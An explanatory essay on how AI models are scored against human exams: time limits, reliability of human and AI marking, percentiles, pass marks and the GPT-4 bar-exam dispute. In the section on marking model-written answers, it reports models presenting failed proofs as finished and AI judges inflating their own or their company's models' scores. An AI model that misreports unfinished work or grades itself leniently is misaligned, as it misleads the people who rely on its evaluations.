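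Anthropic gives a two-hour test to applicants for performance engineering jobs, which involve making software run faster. When it released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, it reported that the model had scored higher than every previous applicant within the time limit. The model made several attempts in parallel, and the system selected among them. In Anthropic's ordinary coding tool, with no time limit, the model only matched the best applicant. The two set-ups differed in other ways too, but parallel attempts seem to have helped more than extra time did.

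Tristan Hume, an engineer at the company, wrote in January 2026 that people could still beat the model when they had unlimited time. So the time limit may have favoured the model, because people had too little time to use their advantage.

At the 2026 IMO in Shanghai, two Chinese companies, RedNote and Huawei, announced perfect scores. Only seven of the 666 human contestants got one. The companies received the problems after the contestants had finished and had to submit answers by a deadline, according to The Standard's *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest*. Chen (2026) reported in *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* that RedNote used the lightest of the three models in its family. An investor, Deedy Das, also gave the problems to four other AI models and reported full marks for all of them. Two years earlier, AI couldn't meet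 the contest's time limit.

### The Korean entrance exam in under five minutes

Ordinary exams now put even less time pressure on the best models. In November 2026, Jung gave three AI products 74 questions from the new Korean university entrance exam, 28 on English reading and 46 on mathematics (*It takes only minutes for AI tool to ace all English, math*, 2026). Claude Opus 5.5, at its "High" effort setting, answered every question correctly. The mathematics formulas were garbled in the text, so the model converted the pages into images. It also used Python to check two probability answers.

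Claude estimated afterwards that it had taken less than five minutes. A model's own estimate of elapsed time is weak evidence, but even if this one were ten times too low, Claude would have finished both subjects in less than half of the 100 minutes that candidates get for mathematics alone. Candidates also answer only 30 of the 46 mathematics questions, because they choose one of three electives.

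*수능 국어 문제 AI한테 던져줬더니 단 '2분' 만에 만점 맞았다* (김, 2026) reported a similar test on the Korean-language paper, in which AI answered all 56 questions correctly in two minutes. Claude got full marks and ChatGPT got 76.

For Claude, these papers were neither speeded tests nor power tests, because it lost no marks to time or difficulty. The weaker products lost marks, but not because of the exam's time limit. The free version of Perplexity got 71 of the 74 questions right, got one wrong, and left two blank because it couldn't read a chart and a graph.

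The free version of ChatGPT answered all the English questions correctly in about 10 seconds. In mathematics, it got 32 right and two wrong, and marked 12 answers as unconfirmed. Twelve unfinished answers would suggest that a person ran out of time. ChatGPT had plenty of time by human standards, so the cause must be something else, perhaps a limit on how much computing the free version can use.

A time limit short enough to affect Claude could have produced a strange ranking. Perplexity took an estimated 130 seconds or less for both subjects, so with a limit of two and a half minutes it could have kept its 71 correct answers, while Claude might not have finished. Jung cautions that this wasn't a controlled ranking, because the timings were approximate and the products had different settings and tools.

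### Which limits are worth keeping

Speed and cost matter to people who use models, which is a good reason to include them in a test. A time limit alone can hide large differences in cost. In October 2026, First Proof, a non-profit that tests AI on research mathematics, gave each of five systems 24 hours for the same ten problems, with no human help (First Proof, 2026). One of the systems, ProofCouncil, is a harness, which is software that breaks a problem into steps, checks the work and can call a model many times. It solved two more problems than GPT-6 Astra, the model it uses, but cost 52 times as much, or about $926 for each extra problem.

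An institute might pay that for a proof it needs, but a student would probably choose Astra alone. Spending money didn't guarantee success either, since a system built on the downloadable model Kimi K3 cost about $2,000 and solved nothing.

The objection to applying exam time limits to models is that examiners set them for people, based on how fast candidates read, think and write. When a candidate finishes a hard paper on time, we can infer that she has practised the methods and will probably keep up at university, but a model may finish on time because it ran on more chips.

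Both arguments are reasonable, but they concern different limits. Users' needs justify limits on cost or waiting time, but give no reason to copy an exam's two-hour limit. Someone chatting to a model may want an answer in seconds, while a mathematician may happily wait a day for a proof. The human time limit is necessary only to claim that a model matched people in the same time. Even then, readers need to know how many attempts the model made and how much computing it used.

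Publishing the score next to the price is often more informative. *DeepSeek wins IMO Gold on 12 cents*, by the coding-tool company Cline, reports both for eight models on the 2026 IMO problems. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 42 out of 42 for $3.23, and Claude Fable 5 scored 41 for $17.20. DeepSeek V4 Flash scored 30, one point above the gold-medal threshold, for $0.12. Under a one-dollar limit, DeepSeek's 30 would have been the best result.

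However, those prices understate the cost of a medal. Cline ran each model several times and kept its best score on each problem, but the price covers only the best run. A contestant gets one attempt at the paper, and DeepSeek would have missed the gold with two fewer points.

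## How far can marks for written answers be trusted?

On an Olympiad paper, two points out of 42 can depend on who marks the proofs. An answer key avoids this problem because every marker gives the same answer the same score, but the working doesn't affect the score.

Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, measured how often marking against an answer key misses errors in reasoning. They had GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each write numbered solutions to 79 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, 237 solutions in all. The final answer was correct in 154 solutions, which would all have received full marks under an answer key, but 24 of them (16%) contained an error in the reasoning.

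Marking by the key can also be too harsh. *Large Scale AI Grading of Handwritten Physics Assessments* (2026) describes an Olympiad script in which the working reached the right expression, but the version copied into the answer box was off by a factor of two. Sometimes the key is wrong. Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues looked closely at 99 of the physics questions and found 16 whose official answer was incorrect or made no physical sense.

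But reading the working makes the score depend on the reader. In a pilot for the same study, six annotators checked 18 solutions. Any two of them agreed 93% of the time on whether the final answer was right and 86% of the time on whether the solution contained an error, but only 43% of the time on which step was the first wrong one. Examiners have to make judgements like this when they decide how many marks to give a flawed solution.

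### Measuring disagreement

In double marking, two examiners mark every answer without seeing each other's marks. The simplest way to compare them is to count how often they give the same mark, but this treats a gap of one mark and a gap of four as equally bad. Researchers therefore often use quadratic weighted kappa:

kappa = 1 − (average squared difference between the two marks for an answer) / (average squared difference if the marks are paired at random)

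Suppose four examiners mark the same five answers to a six-mark question:

| | Examiner A | Examiner B | Examiner C | Examiner D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Answer 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Answer 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Answer 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Answer 5 | 6 | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| Same mark as A | | 60% | 80% | 20% |
| Average squared difference from A | | 0.4 | 3.2 | 4.0 |
| The same, with marks paired at random | | 6.0 | 6.4 | 4.0 |
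| Kappa with A | | 0.93 | 0.50 | 0 |

The random figure is the average over all 25 ways of pairing one of A's marks with one of the other examiner's. C gives the same mark as A more often than B does, but C's one gap of four marks counts for more than B's two gaps of one. D gives every answer three marks and is never more than three away from A, but D's kappa is zero because identical marks contain no information about which answers are better.

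Kappa also depends on how much the answers vary in quality. If the answers were so alike that pairing marks at random gave an average squared difference of 0.8 instead of 6, the same disagreements between A and B would lower kappa to 0.5.

### From exam answers to proofs

*SciEx* (2024) was an early test of models on written university exams. Experts marked the models' answers to computer science questions in English and German, and the best model averaged 59.4%. When language models marked the answers, their marks had a correlation of 0.948 with the experts'. Even a very high correlation doesn't rule out lenient marking, because a marker who gave every script 10 points more than the experts did would still have a perfect correlation with their marks.

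A year later, marking models' working gave a very different picture of their mathematical ability. Leading models already scored about as well as the best human contestants on AIME, which asks only for final answers. In *Proof or Bluff?*, Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) gave 11 models the next stage of the same competition, the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO), which requires full proofs. Each model tried all six problems four times. The markers were four experts who had competed at or near international level, and two of them independently marked each proof out of seven.

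The best model, a version of DeepSeek R1, averaged 12.6 points out of 42. Seven of the 11 models scored below 5%, and only one of their 168 solutions got full marks. Much of the failure was in the logic. The models often made unjustified steps or called essential ones trivial, though they were generally good at algebra and arithmetic.

Models have become much better since then, earning gold-medal scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025 and perfect scores in 2026. Google DeepMind says official coordinators marked Gemini's 2025 proofs by the same criteria they used for students.

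Marking is now harder because the best models are attempting research problems. In June 2026, First Proof paid experts to spend two days at Harvard reviewing AI proofs. A typical proof takes half a year or more to review, according to Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet*. The experts accepted a proof if its flaws were minor and easy to fix, a common standard at journals. Some answers were borderline, so the final scores were slightly uncertain.

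A proof written in a formal language such as Lean doesn't need a human marker, because a computer checks every step. But the computer gives no partial credit, and Petrov and colleagues point out that it can reject an otherwise valid proof over a small mistake.

### Two studies of students' work

Two studies from 2026 reached nearly opposite conclusions about whether AI can mark students' answers.

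Fox, Samra and Jung (2026), in *LLM Performance on a Real, Double-Marked GCSE Benchmark*, used 32,534 answers from mock GCSEs, the exams that pupils in England, Wales and Northern Ireland take at about 16. Two qualified examiners marked each answer. The models then marked it with the question, the mark scheme and a one-line instruction, and with little or no reasoning before they answered. In every subject, the best model agreed with the examiners more closely than the examiners agreed with each other:

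| Subject | Best model | Kappa, model with examiners | Kappa, examiners with each other |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | GPT-5.5 | 0.75 | 0.65 |
| Mathematics | Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| Sciences | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.74 | 0.69 |

All three authors work for Medly AI, which supplied the mock exams and would benefit if schools trusted AI marking. They have released part of the data, so other researchers can check some of the results. The English figures are based on only eight questions.

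A model doesn't have to be a superhuman marker to be closer to two examiners than they are to each other. If an answer deserves five marks and the examiners give it four and six, a model that gives it five is one mark from each of them, while they are two marks apart. The gap between two examiners comes from both of their errors, so replacing one of them with a model that makes smaller errors than a typical examiner narrows the typical gap, as long as the model's and examiners' errors are unrelated. Fox and colleagues caution that two examiners can't represent examiners in general.

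In *Machine—human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments*, Corsi, Abo-Tabik and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash mark 761 psychology assignments from three British universities. The highest agreement with human markers (kappa) for any model or combination of models was 0.62 at Cambridge, 0.42 at Nottingham and 0.35 at Manchester Metropolitan. No model was best at all three, and each model had a different best prompt. Giving the models the university's full marking criteria helped none of them and made Gemini noticeably less accurate.

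All three models also pulled marks towards the low 60s. On average, they gave about 12 marks too many to assignments that people had marked below 50, and about 12 too few to first-class work (70 or above). When people put two assignments 10 marks apart, the models put them only about three marks apart.

Part of this pattern would appear with any second marker. An unusually high mark is probably due partly to a generous examiner, so a new examiner would tend to give the same assignment a lower one. But two human examiners would normally spread their marks about equally widely, while the spread of the models' marks was only 46% to 83% of the human spread, so at least some of the compression comes from how the models mark.

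Kappa falls less than one might expect when an examiner uses a narrower range of marks. In the earlier example, an examiner who moved each of A's marks halfway towards three would still have a kappa of 0.8 with A.

Corsi and colleagues tried telling the models not to bunch their marks in the middle, but this made none of them more accurate. They also averaged the three models' marks, which was no better than using the best single model because the models made similar mistakes. All three erred in the same direction on 63% of the assignments, compared with the 19% expected if their errors were independent.

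### Why the results differ

Both studies can be right, because marking a short physics answer is a different task from marking an essay. *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues, 2026) compared several tasks within one subject at Durham University. The table shows rank correlations, which are 1 if two markers put the answers in the same order and about 0 if their orders are unrelated.

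| Task | AI markers with people | People with each other |
|---|---|---|
| School and textbook questions, with the solution | 0.82 to 0.89 | Not reported; three markers agreed on 77% of answers |
| University exam questions, without the solution | 0.61 to 0.69 | One marker only |
| Graphs from a programming course | 0.84 to 0.91 | About 0.8 |
| Short essays | −0.10 to 0.15 | 0.05 |

The AI markers ranked the essays differently from the human markers, who also disagreed with each other about the order. When the models also saw sample essays with their marks, their average error fell from about 13 marks out of 100 to about three, which is smaller than the average difference of about seven marks between human markers. But their rank correlation with the human marks stayed near zero, so the models had learned the usual range of marks without getting any better at telling which essays people preferred.

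Most of the GCSE answers resemble the first row of this table, because examiners mark them against a detailed scheme. The psychology assignments are closer to the last row. But the type of task can't explain everything, because the GCSE data include English essays, on which GPT-5.5 reached a kappa of 0.75. Fox and colleagues deliberately chose answers from the full range of ability, which makes a high kappa easier to get. The Durham essays were much more alike, with human marks mostly in the 60s.

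The spread of marks doesn't explain the differences between the three universities either. Marks varied most at Manchester Metropolitan, where agreement was lowest. The models' average error there was 3.1 marks larger than at Cambridge, and the different mix of grades accounts for only 0.4 marks of that. The rest could come from the assignments, the students' writing or the human marking. Each assignment had only one agreed human mark, so we can't tell whether the examiners at Manchester Metropolitan were less consistent.

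The two studies also compared the models against different standards. The models' best kappa at Cambridge, 0.62, is only slightly below the 0.65 between the two examiners on GCSE English. A researcher who wants to use an AI marker for an exam therefore needs double-marked answers from that exam, because a good result on another exam may not carry over.

### Marking what a model wrote

An AI marker that works well on pupils' answers may not work on models' answers, which are what benchmarks need marked. A pupil who doesn't understand a problem often leaves a gap or stops. In *Proof or Bluff?*, the models' answers almost always presented the problem as solved, with failed attempts written up as finished proofs.

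Petrov and colleagues also had three models mark these proofs, giving them the mark scheme, a correct solution and an example of a marked proof. Two of the three, o3-mini and Claude 3.7, gave far too many points. The human experts gave o3-mini's proofs an average of 0.9 out of 42, while o3-mini gave its own proofs an average of 19.5.

The third, o4-mini, was closer to the experts but favoured models from its own company. It gave OpenAI's four models about 8.5 points too many on average and the other seven about 2.8 too many. The experts gave OpenAI's o1-pro and Alibaba's QwQ the same score, 1.2, but o4-mini gave them 12.8 and 7.1. Petrov and colleagues put the bias at 41.3% more points for OpenAI's answers. Not every judge favours its own company's models. OpenAI's o3-mini gave OpenAI's models slightly fewer points than the others, and Claude 3.7 gave them slightly more.

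AI markers don't generally favour AI writing. In the Durham study, human markers gave the student essays and the AI essays almost the same average mark, 66.2 and 66.4, but the AI markers gave the AI essays lower marks.

The structured physics answers in that study all came from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so they show how AI markers handle another model's mistakes. On 13 of the 1,151 school and textbook questions, all five AI markers gave full marks to an answer that people had given zero. These answers were short calculations with sensible units and believable numbers. In one, GPT-3.5 was asked for the total force on the bottom of a swimming pool and left out the pressure of the air above the water.

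When the AI markers were given the official solution, they made this mistake on only two questions. But the solution made them stricter about correct answers in an unexpected form, such as 9.361 yards where the textbook had 9.4. The number of correct answers that all five marked as worthless rose from nine to 12.

AI markers also relied too heavily on the solution they were given. Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues gave them false solutions, for instance with the sign changed or the main number doubled. The average error of the five models' combined mark was 8% of the available marks with the correct solution, 13% with no solution and 32% with a false one. About 16% of the official answers to those physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam were faulty. If the solutions given to AI markers were false at that rate, the average error would be about 12%, only slightly below the 13% with no solution.

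Newer models are better at marking other models' work. In *Using Large Language Models in Physics Education*, Donaldson, Nawaz and colleagues (2026) had several generations of models mark GPT-4o's solutions to 18 university physics problems. For models from 2024 and early 2025, the correlation between their marks and human marks ranged from 0.26 to 0.84. For Gemini 3.0 Pro and ChatGPT-5.1, it was 0.92. Some of the gain may come from the newer models marking each solution separately, whereas the older ones marked three at once.

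Even at 0.92, ChatGPT-5.1 was lenient with bad work. The line of best fit implies that it would give about 31% to a solution that a person gave zero. Donaldson and colleagues also found that models marked perfect handwritten solutions almost exactly as people did but made much larger errors on flawed ones. One flawed solution used 0.16 metres instead of 0.15. Gemini 2.5 Flash treated this as a slip and gave four marks out of five, while the human marker gave one. An examiner who gives credit for later steps that follow from a mistake might well agree with Gemini's mark.

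Proofs are even harder to mark reliably. In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) planted errors in correct solutions to the 2025 USAMO problems to make 48 proofs worth from zero to seven points. Two experts' marks agreed with a kappa of 0.76. None of the models reached 0.70, even with the mark scheme and a correct solution, and without those the best reached 0.53. However, people wrote the planted errors, which may differ from the ones models make, and the team didn't test the strongest models of late 2026.

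A raw agreement rate, such as the 90% for LiveK12Bench's judges, can make an AI judge look better than it is. If nine in ten solutions were sound, a judge that approved everything would also agree with the experts 90% of the time.

### What to publish with the score

A credible marked exam needs human markers who don't know which answers came from a model, as in the study by Walker and colleagues. Petrov and colleagues removed the models' names at first, but the proofs from five models they added later weren't fully anonymous, and those five included the four highest scorers. The gap between those four and the rest is probably too large for marker bias to explain, but blind marking would have ruled that bias out.

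The mark scheme should be public so that others can re-mark the answers or challenge a decision. The USAMO has no public mark scheme, so Petrov and colleagues wrote their own and published it with the markers' notes.

Each answer should also have two independent marks. If having people mark everything twice would cost too much, AI markers can help decide which answers to re-mark. In the Durham study, a person who re-marked the fifth of the school and textbook answers on which the AI markers disagreed most would have corrected 59% of the AI markers' total error. This method worked less well for university exam questions, and for essays it was worse than choosing answers at random.

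Finally, researchers should report how often and by how much the markers disagreed, so that readers can estimate a margin of error. The two experts in the study by Ospanov and colleagues gave the same mark to 58% of the proofs and were within one point on 85%. Their typical difference (the root mean square) was 1.1 points per proof. If differences on separate problems are independent, their totals for a six-problem paper would typically differ by about 2.7 points out of 42. Averaging their marks would cut the error due to the choice of marker by about 30%. Experts would disagree less about complete proofs than about these deliberately flawed ones, but even a total two points lower would have left DeepSeek without its gold medal.

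## What does a percentile or a pass mark mean for a model?

DeepSeek needed 29 points for a gold medal because of how well the human contestants did. The Olympiad's organisers set the threshold after the marking so that roughly one contestant in 12 gets gold. An easier set of problems would have raised the threshold.

A percentile is the share of a norm group that a test-taker outscored. The norm group is the set of people whose scores define the scale. Someone who runs a marathon in four hours might be at the 60th percentile in a city race and the 0th at the Olympics. Examiners usually set a pass mark differently, by judging what a candidate should be able to do.

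### How a panel sets a pass mark

Many licensing exams use the Angoff method, after the American psychologist William Angoff. Each judge on a panel imagines a candidate who is only just competent to practise, then estimates her chance of answering each question correctly. The sum of a judge's estimates is the score that such a candidate would get on average. Here is a small example with three judges and five questions:

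| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 | Question 4 | Question 5 | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | 90% | 80% | 60% | 50% | 30% | 3.1 |
| Judge B | 80% | 70% | 60% | 40% | 20% | 2.7 |
| Judge C | 90% | 90% | 70% | 60% | 40% | 3.5 |

The average is 3.1 out of five, or 62%, so the pass mark for 100 questions like these would be 62. Judge B alone would have set it at 54 and Judge C at 70. Real panels have more judges, who discuss their estimates and often look at how candidates did on the questions.

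The judges imagined a human candidate, who would usually get the easy questions right and some of the hard ones wrong. A model could also score 62 by answering the hard questions correctly and missing some that every lawyer knows. The judges never considered whether such a candidate should pass.

Some exams require both a minimum score and a minimum rank. In Taiwan, candidates for the bar must finish in the top 33% and score more than 400 points, according to *TW-LegalBench* (2026).

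### GPT-4 takes the bar exam

Most American states require lawyers to pass a bar exam, and many use the Uniform Bar Exam. It takes 12 hours over two days and has 400 points. Half the points are for 200 multiple-choice questions, 120 are for six essays, and 80 are for two practical tasks, such as drafting a memo from a file of documents. Each state sets its own pass mark, between 260 and 273. States generally don't set a minimum score for each part.

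Katz, Bommarito and colleagues (2024), in *GPT-4 passes the bar exam*, gave GPT-4 all three parts of the exam. Its multiple-choice score of 75.7% converted to 157 points; the average candidate gets about 68% of those questions right. Two of the researchers, a law professor and a practising lawyer, marked the written answers at an average of 4.2 out of six, worth 84 points for the essays and 56 for the practical tasks. The total was 297. With the best prompt on the multiple-choice part, it would have been 298, the figure OpenAI reported.

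When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it announced that the model had scored in around the top 10% of test-takers on the bar exam. The legal journalist Bob Ambrogi repeated the figure in his report on the launch. Illinois Institute of Technology, the lead researcher's university, also repeated it in *GPT-4 Passes the Bar Exam*, but paired the 90th percentile with a score of "75 percent on the bar exam". The 75 percent was GPT-4's accuracy on the multiple-choice half, while the percentile was for the whole exam.

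OpenAI gave no source for the percentile. Katz and colleagues mentioned it only in a footnote to the first draft of *GPT-4 Passes the Bar Exam*, which cited an unnamed chart from "a recent exam administration" as placing GPT-4's score near the 90th percentile. The National Conference of Bar Examiners, which writes the exam, doesn't publish percentiles, so any such figure is an estimate.

### The February candidates

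Eric Martínez, a doctoral student at MIT, disputed the figure two months later. His main objection, according to Reuters' *Stellar or so-so?* (2023), was about the norm group. The 90th percentile matches a chart for the Illinois exam of February 2019. Most law graduates take the bar in July, and many of those who take it in February failed the previous summer. In Illinois in February 2021, for instance, 426 of the 710 candidates were repeating the exam.

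In the District of Columbia in 2024, 45% of candidates passed the bar exam in February and 79% passed in July, according to The Bar Examiner's *Persons Taking and Passing the 2024 Bar Examination* (2025).

The gap remains in 2026. The national average on the multiple-choice part was 131.2 points in February (ABA Journal's *Repeat test takers drag down bar pass rates for February exam*) and 140.7 in July (TaxProf Blog's *July MBE Scores Fall*). If scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of about 17 points in both months, GPT-4's 157 would be at about the 93rd percentile in February and the 83rd in July.

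Martínez compared GPT-4 with four groups:

| Compared with | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Written parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| February candidates in Illinois | 90th | 95th | 69th |
| July candidates in Illinois | 68th | 86th | 48th |
| First-time candidates | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
| First-time candidates who passed | 45th | 69th | 15th |

Each row uses the same answers and marks. The July figure comes from another Illinois chart, but Martínez calculated the last two rows himself because nobody publishes those groups' scores.

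### From an average to a percentile

He started from the official average for first-time candidates on the multiple-choice part, 143.8 points. Examiners scale the written marks to have about the same average and spread, so he doubled the multiple-choice average to estimate the average for the whole exam, 287.6.

He also needed the standard deviation, which he worked out from New York's results:

standard deviation = (pass mark − average) / z

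Here z is the point on a standard bell curve where the share of people below it equals the share who failed. If 16% fail, z is about −1, so the pass mark is about one standard deviation below the average. Martínez's table of percentiles implies a standard deviation of about 35 points. GPT-4's 298 is then 0.3 standard deviations above the average, and about 62% of a bell curve lies below that point.

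For the last row, he removed everyone below 270, the most common pass mark. His table puts 31% of first-time candidates below 270 and 62% below GPT-4, so GPT-4 beat this share of those who passed:

(62 − 31) / (100 − 31) = 45%

Martínez gives this 45th percentile in his results but the 48th in his summary and conclusions. The 45th is correct for a score of 298. The 48th corresponds to a score of 300, which is above 64% of first-time candidates in his table, since (64 − 31) / 69 is 48%.

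The method assumes that scores follow a bell curve and that a national average can be paired with one state's pass rate. The second assumption is doubtful because New York's candidates may not be typical. But the conclusion that GPT-4 was slightly below the middle of those who passed that year doesn't depend much on it. With a standard deviation of 30 instead of 35, GPT-4 would be at the 49th percentile of that group, and with 40 it would be at the 41st.

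### Doubts about the essays

The written parts lower GPT-4's rank, and its score on them is also the least certain. Martínez pointed out that Katz and colleagues had marked the answers without the official rules. They compared GPT-4's answers with Maryland's published "representative good answers", but nobody outside the state's board knows what marks those got. The markers had no training as bar examiners. Official markers also practise on 30 essays first so that they mark to the same standard, and they don't know who wrote each essay.

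Katz and colleagues agreed that they couldn't reproduce the official process. They wrote that they had debated each mark and tried to be conservative, and that other lawyers who saw a selection of the answers rated them at least as highly as they had. They had also given GPT-4 the parts of each question one at a time, which candidates can't choose to do, because it wrote fuller answers that way.

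Another problem is that Katz and colleagues seem to have converted the marks to points in simple proportion, whereas real examiners scale them against other candidates' marks. GPT-4's 84 and 56 points are each 70% of the maximum for that part, and its mark of 4.2 out of six is also 70%. Depending on how the other candidates did, 4.2 could have earned more or fewer than 140 points in total.

Martínez calculates that if GPT-4 had scored just nine points lower on the written parts, it would have fallen from the 42nd percentile to the 24th among first-time candidates, and to below the 5th among those who passed.

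The pass is much more certain. GPT-4 scored 157 points on the multiple-choice part, so it needed only 113 of the 200 written points to reach 270, and it got 140. Martínez accepted that the marking would have to be wildly wrong to change that result.

### The reply

Katz and Bommarito told Reuters that they stood by the 90th-percentile estimate. They called it conservative because they had left out GPT-4's high essay scores and used results from before the pandemic, which may have set law students back.

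Neither reason addresses the February candidates. On the July chart, a score of 320 would have been at the 90th percentile, 22 points more than GPT-4 got. The pandemic could explain the gap only if it had lowered the average candidate's score by about that much. By comparison, the average on the multiple-choice part fell by 1.7 points between July 2025 and July 2026, which TaxProf Blog considered large enough to report. Better essay marks could close some of the gap, but a percentile for a score of 297 or 298 can't reflect them.

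Martínez is right about the model's percentile, and Katz and colleagues are right that it passed. A percentile is also less informative on the bar exam than on a university entrance exam, because bar candidates have little reason to aim far above the pass mark. Someone who stops studying once she is confident of scoring 280 may be a better lawyer than someone who scores 310.

### Current models

The newest results on the American bar exam come from Descrybe, a company that sells legal AI. In March 2026, it tested its own system and three general models on 200 multiple-choice questions. *AI Built for Law Outperforms ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini* (2026) reports 200 correct answers for Descrybe's system, 187 for ChatGPT 5.2, 184 for Gemini 3 Pro and 177 for Claude Opus 4.5. The test appears to be the practice exam on which GPT-4 got 75.7%. The questions have been on sale for years, and Descrybe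 acknowledges that they may have been in any of the systems' training data.

At scores this high, it makes little difference which group of candidates a model is compared with. Martínez converts 70.9% correct to about 150 points and 79.5% to about 164. Extending that line would give Claude, the lowest scorer of the three, about 179 points. That would place it at about the 98th percentile of first-time candidates and the 97th of those who passed the multiple-choice part, whereas GPT-4's rank differed by 10 percentile points between the same two groups. The three general models are now several releases old.

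The essay results are less settled. At the University of Maryland, Andrew Blair-Stanek, Donald Tobin and colleagues gave GPT-5.5 their law school finals in spring 2026 and graded it on the same curve as their students. According to TaxProf Blog's *Is AI’s Law School Exam Performance Plateauing?* (2026), its grades ranged from A+ to B+, and they judged it "far short of superhuman". A year earlier, o3 got grades from A+ to B. Grades also stop at A+, so they can't show progress beyond that.

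The argument over GPT-4's rank therefore matters little for current models. Ten jurisdictions were also due to switch in July 2026 to a new bar exam that tests lawyers' skills more and memory less, so the old percentile charts won't apply to it. But the mistake is easy to repeat with any exam, because a company can compare its model with the weakest group of candidates and still report a true percentile.

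### Passing elsewhere

Models had less impressive results on written bar exams in Asia. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) tested eight models and 42 students on three essay questions from the Thai bar exam. The pass mark was 15 out of 30, and 15 of the students (36%) reached it. The study reports two passes among the models (25%), but three of the scores it lists are above the pass mark (20 each for Claude 4.6 Opus and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and 16 for GPT-5.4 Pro). Three passes would make the models' rate 38%, slightly above the students' rate, while two would put it well below. Neither rate means much for the models, because the researchers chose which eight to test.

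*TW-LegalBench* compared models with two official thresholds. Five models reached the one for Taiwan's bar, but none reached the one for judges and prosecutors. The best model, the open-weight Qwen3-235B, came close to the average successful candidate for the bar, as did GPT-5 and GPT-5.2. The benchmark left out the Chinese essay, which counts towards the real total, and lowered the bar threshold from 400 to about 350 points to allow for the omission. Two language models did the marking, and lenient marking could easily move a model across a threshold.

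*Are LLMs Court-Ready?* (2025) compared LLMs with the top human scores on four Indian multiple-choice law exams. Gemini 2.5 Pro beat those scores on all four, by an average of 14.3 marks on the entrance exam for master's degrees in law.

### Medical boards

In medicine, Uriel Katz, Eran Cohen and colleagues (2024, in the journal *NEJM AI*) had a much better norm group than the one in the Illinois charts. They gave GPT-4 Israel's official 2022 exams in five medical specialties and compared its results with those of the residents (doctors still training as specialists) who had taken them. The pass mark was 65%, and GPT-4 passed four of the five exams.

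Its rank varied much more than that suggests. GPT-4 was at about the 75th percentile in psychiatry, the 57th in internal medicine, the 44th in general surgery, the 23rd in obstetrics and gynaecology, and the 17th in paediatrics. Since it failed only one exam, it must have passed at least one in which more than three quarters of the doctors did better.

Test-takers with very different scores can get the same pass. In *Comparison of the Performance of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4*, GPT-4 got 85% across three German licensing exams for medical students, where the pass mark was 60% and the students averaged 76%. GPT-3.5 passed one of the three with 61%, the same official result that GPT-4 got on that exam with 91%.

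These results are for models from 2022 and 2023, so they are weak evidence of what current models can answer. They are still useful because they show both a rank and a pass for the same answers.

### A place at the University of Tokyo

The University of Tokyo uses its entrance exam, which the Todai Robot project gave up on in 2016, to fill a fixed number of places with the highest scorers. The lowest successful score is therefore that of the last person admitted, not a pass mark in the Angoff sense. The university publishes that score each year, which gives AI companies an official threshold to aim for.

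In 2025, the Japanese company LifePrompt gave the new papers to OpenAI's o1 and to DeepSeek R1. Teachers from Kawaijuku, a cram school chain that prepares applicants for the exam, marked the answers. LifePrompt reported that o1 had scored high enough for admission to Natural Sciences III, the course that leads to medicine and the hardest to get into.

This was a stronger test than most, because the papers were new and the teachers who marked the answers knew the exam well. But they had to estimate how the university would mark them, so a narrow pass might really have been a fail. The threshold also reflects competition for about 100 places, and the first applicant below it may be just as capable of studying medicine as the last one above it. Models have improved a lot since then, and Claude's full marks on the Korean papers in 2026 suggest that reaching a threshold like Tokyo's is no longer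 much of a test for the best of them.

### What a pass certifies in a person

Candidates for the American bar exam have normally spent at least seven years in higher education, including law school. Katz and colleagues mention that many states also require a separate exam in professional responsibility. The authorities also check candidates' character and may refuse a licence to someone with a record of fraud. Doctors spend years treating patients under supervision before they become specialists. Examiners can leave these things out of the exam because other people have already checked them.

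*Advanced Financial Reasoning at Scale* (2025) tested models on mock versions of the last of three exams for the CFA, a qualification for investment analysts. Many leading models reached the paper's pass mark of 65%. A person who passes all three real exams still needs about 4,000 hours of relevant work experience before she can use the CFA title.

These requirements change what a pass means. Suppose an exam passes 90% of people who are competent to practise and 40% of those who aren't. If 80% of the law graduates who take it are competent, then 72% of the graduates are competent and pass, and 8% pass without being competent. So 90% of those who pass are competent. If the same exam is open to a group in which only 20% are competent, then 18% of the group are competent and pass, and 32% pass without being competent. So only 36% of those who pass are competent.

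We don't know which group a model resembles. The 40% might also be wrong for models, because a model that has read thousands of similar questions may pass an exam that most unprepared people fail. A pass is therefore weaker evidence about a model than about a law graduate, even if both give the same answers.

A model's conduct is even harder to infer from its exam score. In Descrybe's test, the three general models gave 52 wrong answers, 49 of which contained confident reasoning. On a multiple-choice exam, a confident wrong answer loses no more marks than a hesitant one. A lawyer who confidently gave clients wrong advice could lose her licence, a sanction that doesn't apply to a model.

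### Why a threshold is still useful

Without thresholds, people outside the field can't easily tell what a score means. *Thomson* (Chen, Parker and colleagues, 2026) reports that a new model from the media company Thomson Reuters averaged 78.4% on a set of legal benchmarks, while Claude Opus 4.8 averaged 78.3%. A law firm can use those numbers to help choose between the two models, but a client can't tell from them whether 78% is better than most lawyers would score or too low for a trainee.

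A pass mark partly answers that question because state authorities chose it to protect the public, before any language model took the exam, and no AI company can change it. When GPT-3.5 failed the bar and GPT-4 passed, people who had never heard of a benchmark could understand that something had changed. Taiwan's two thresholds are more informative than an average because they show that models that met the threshold for the bar still fell short of the one for judges.

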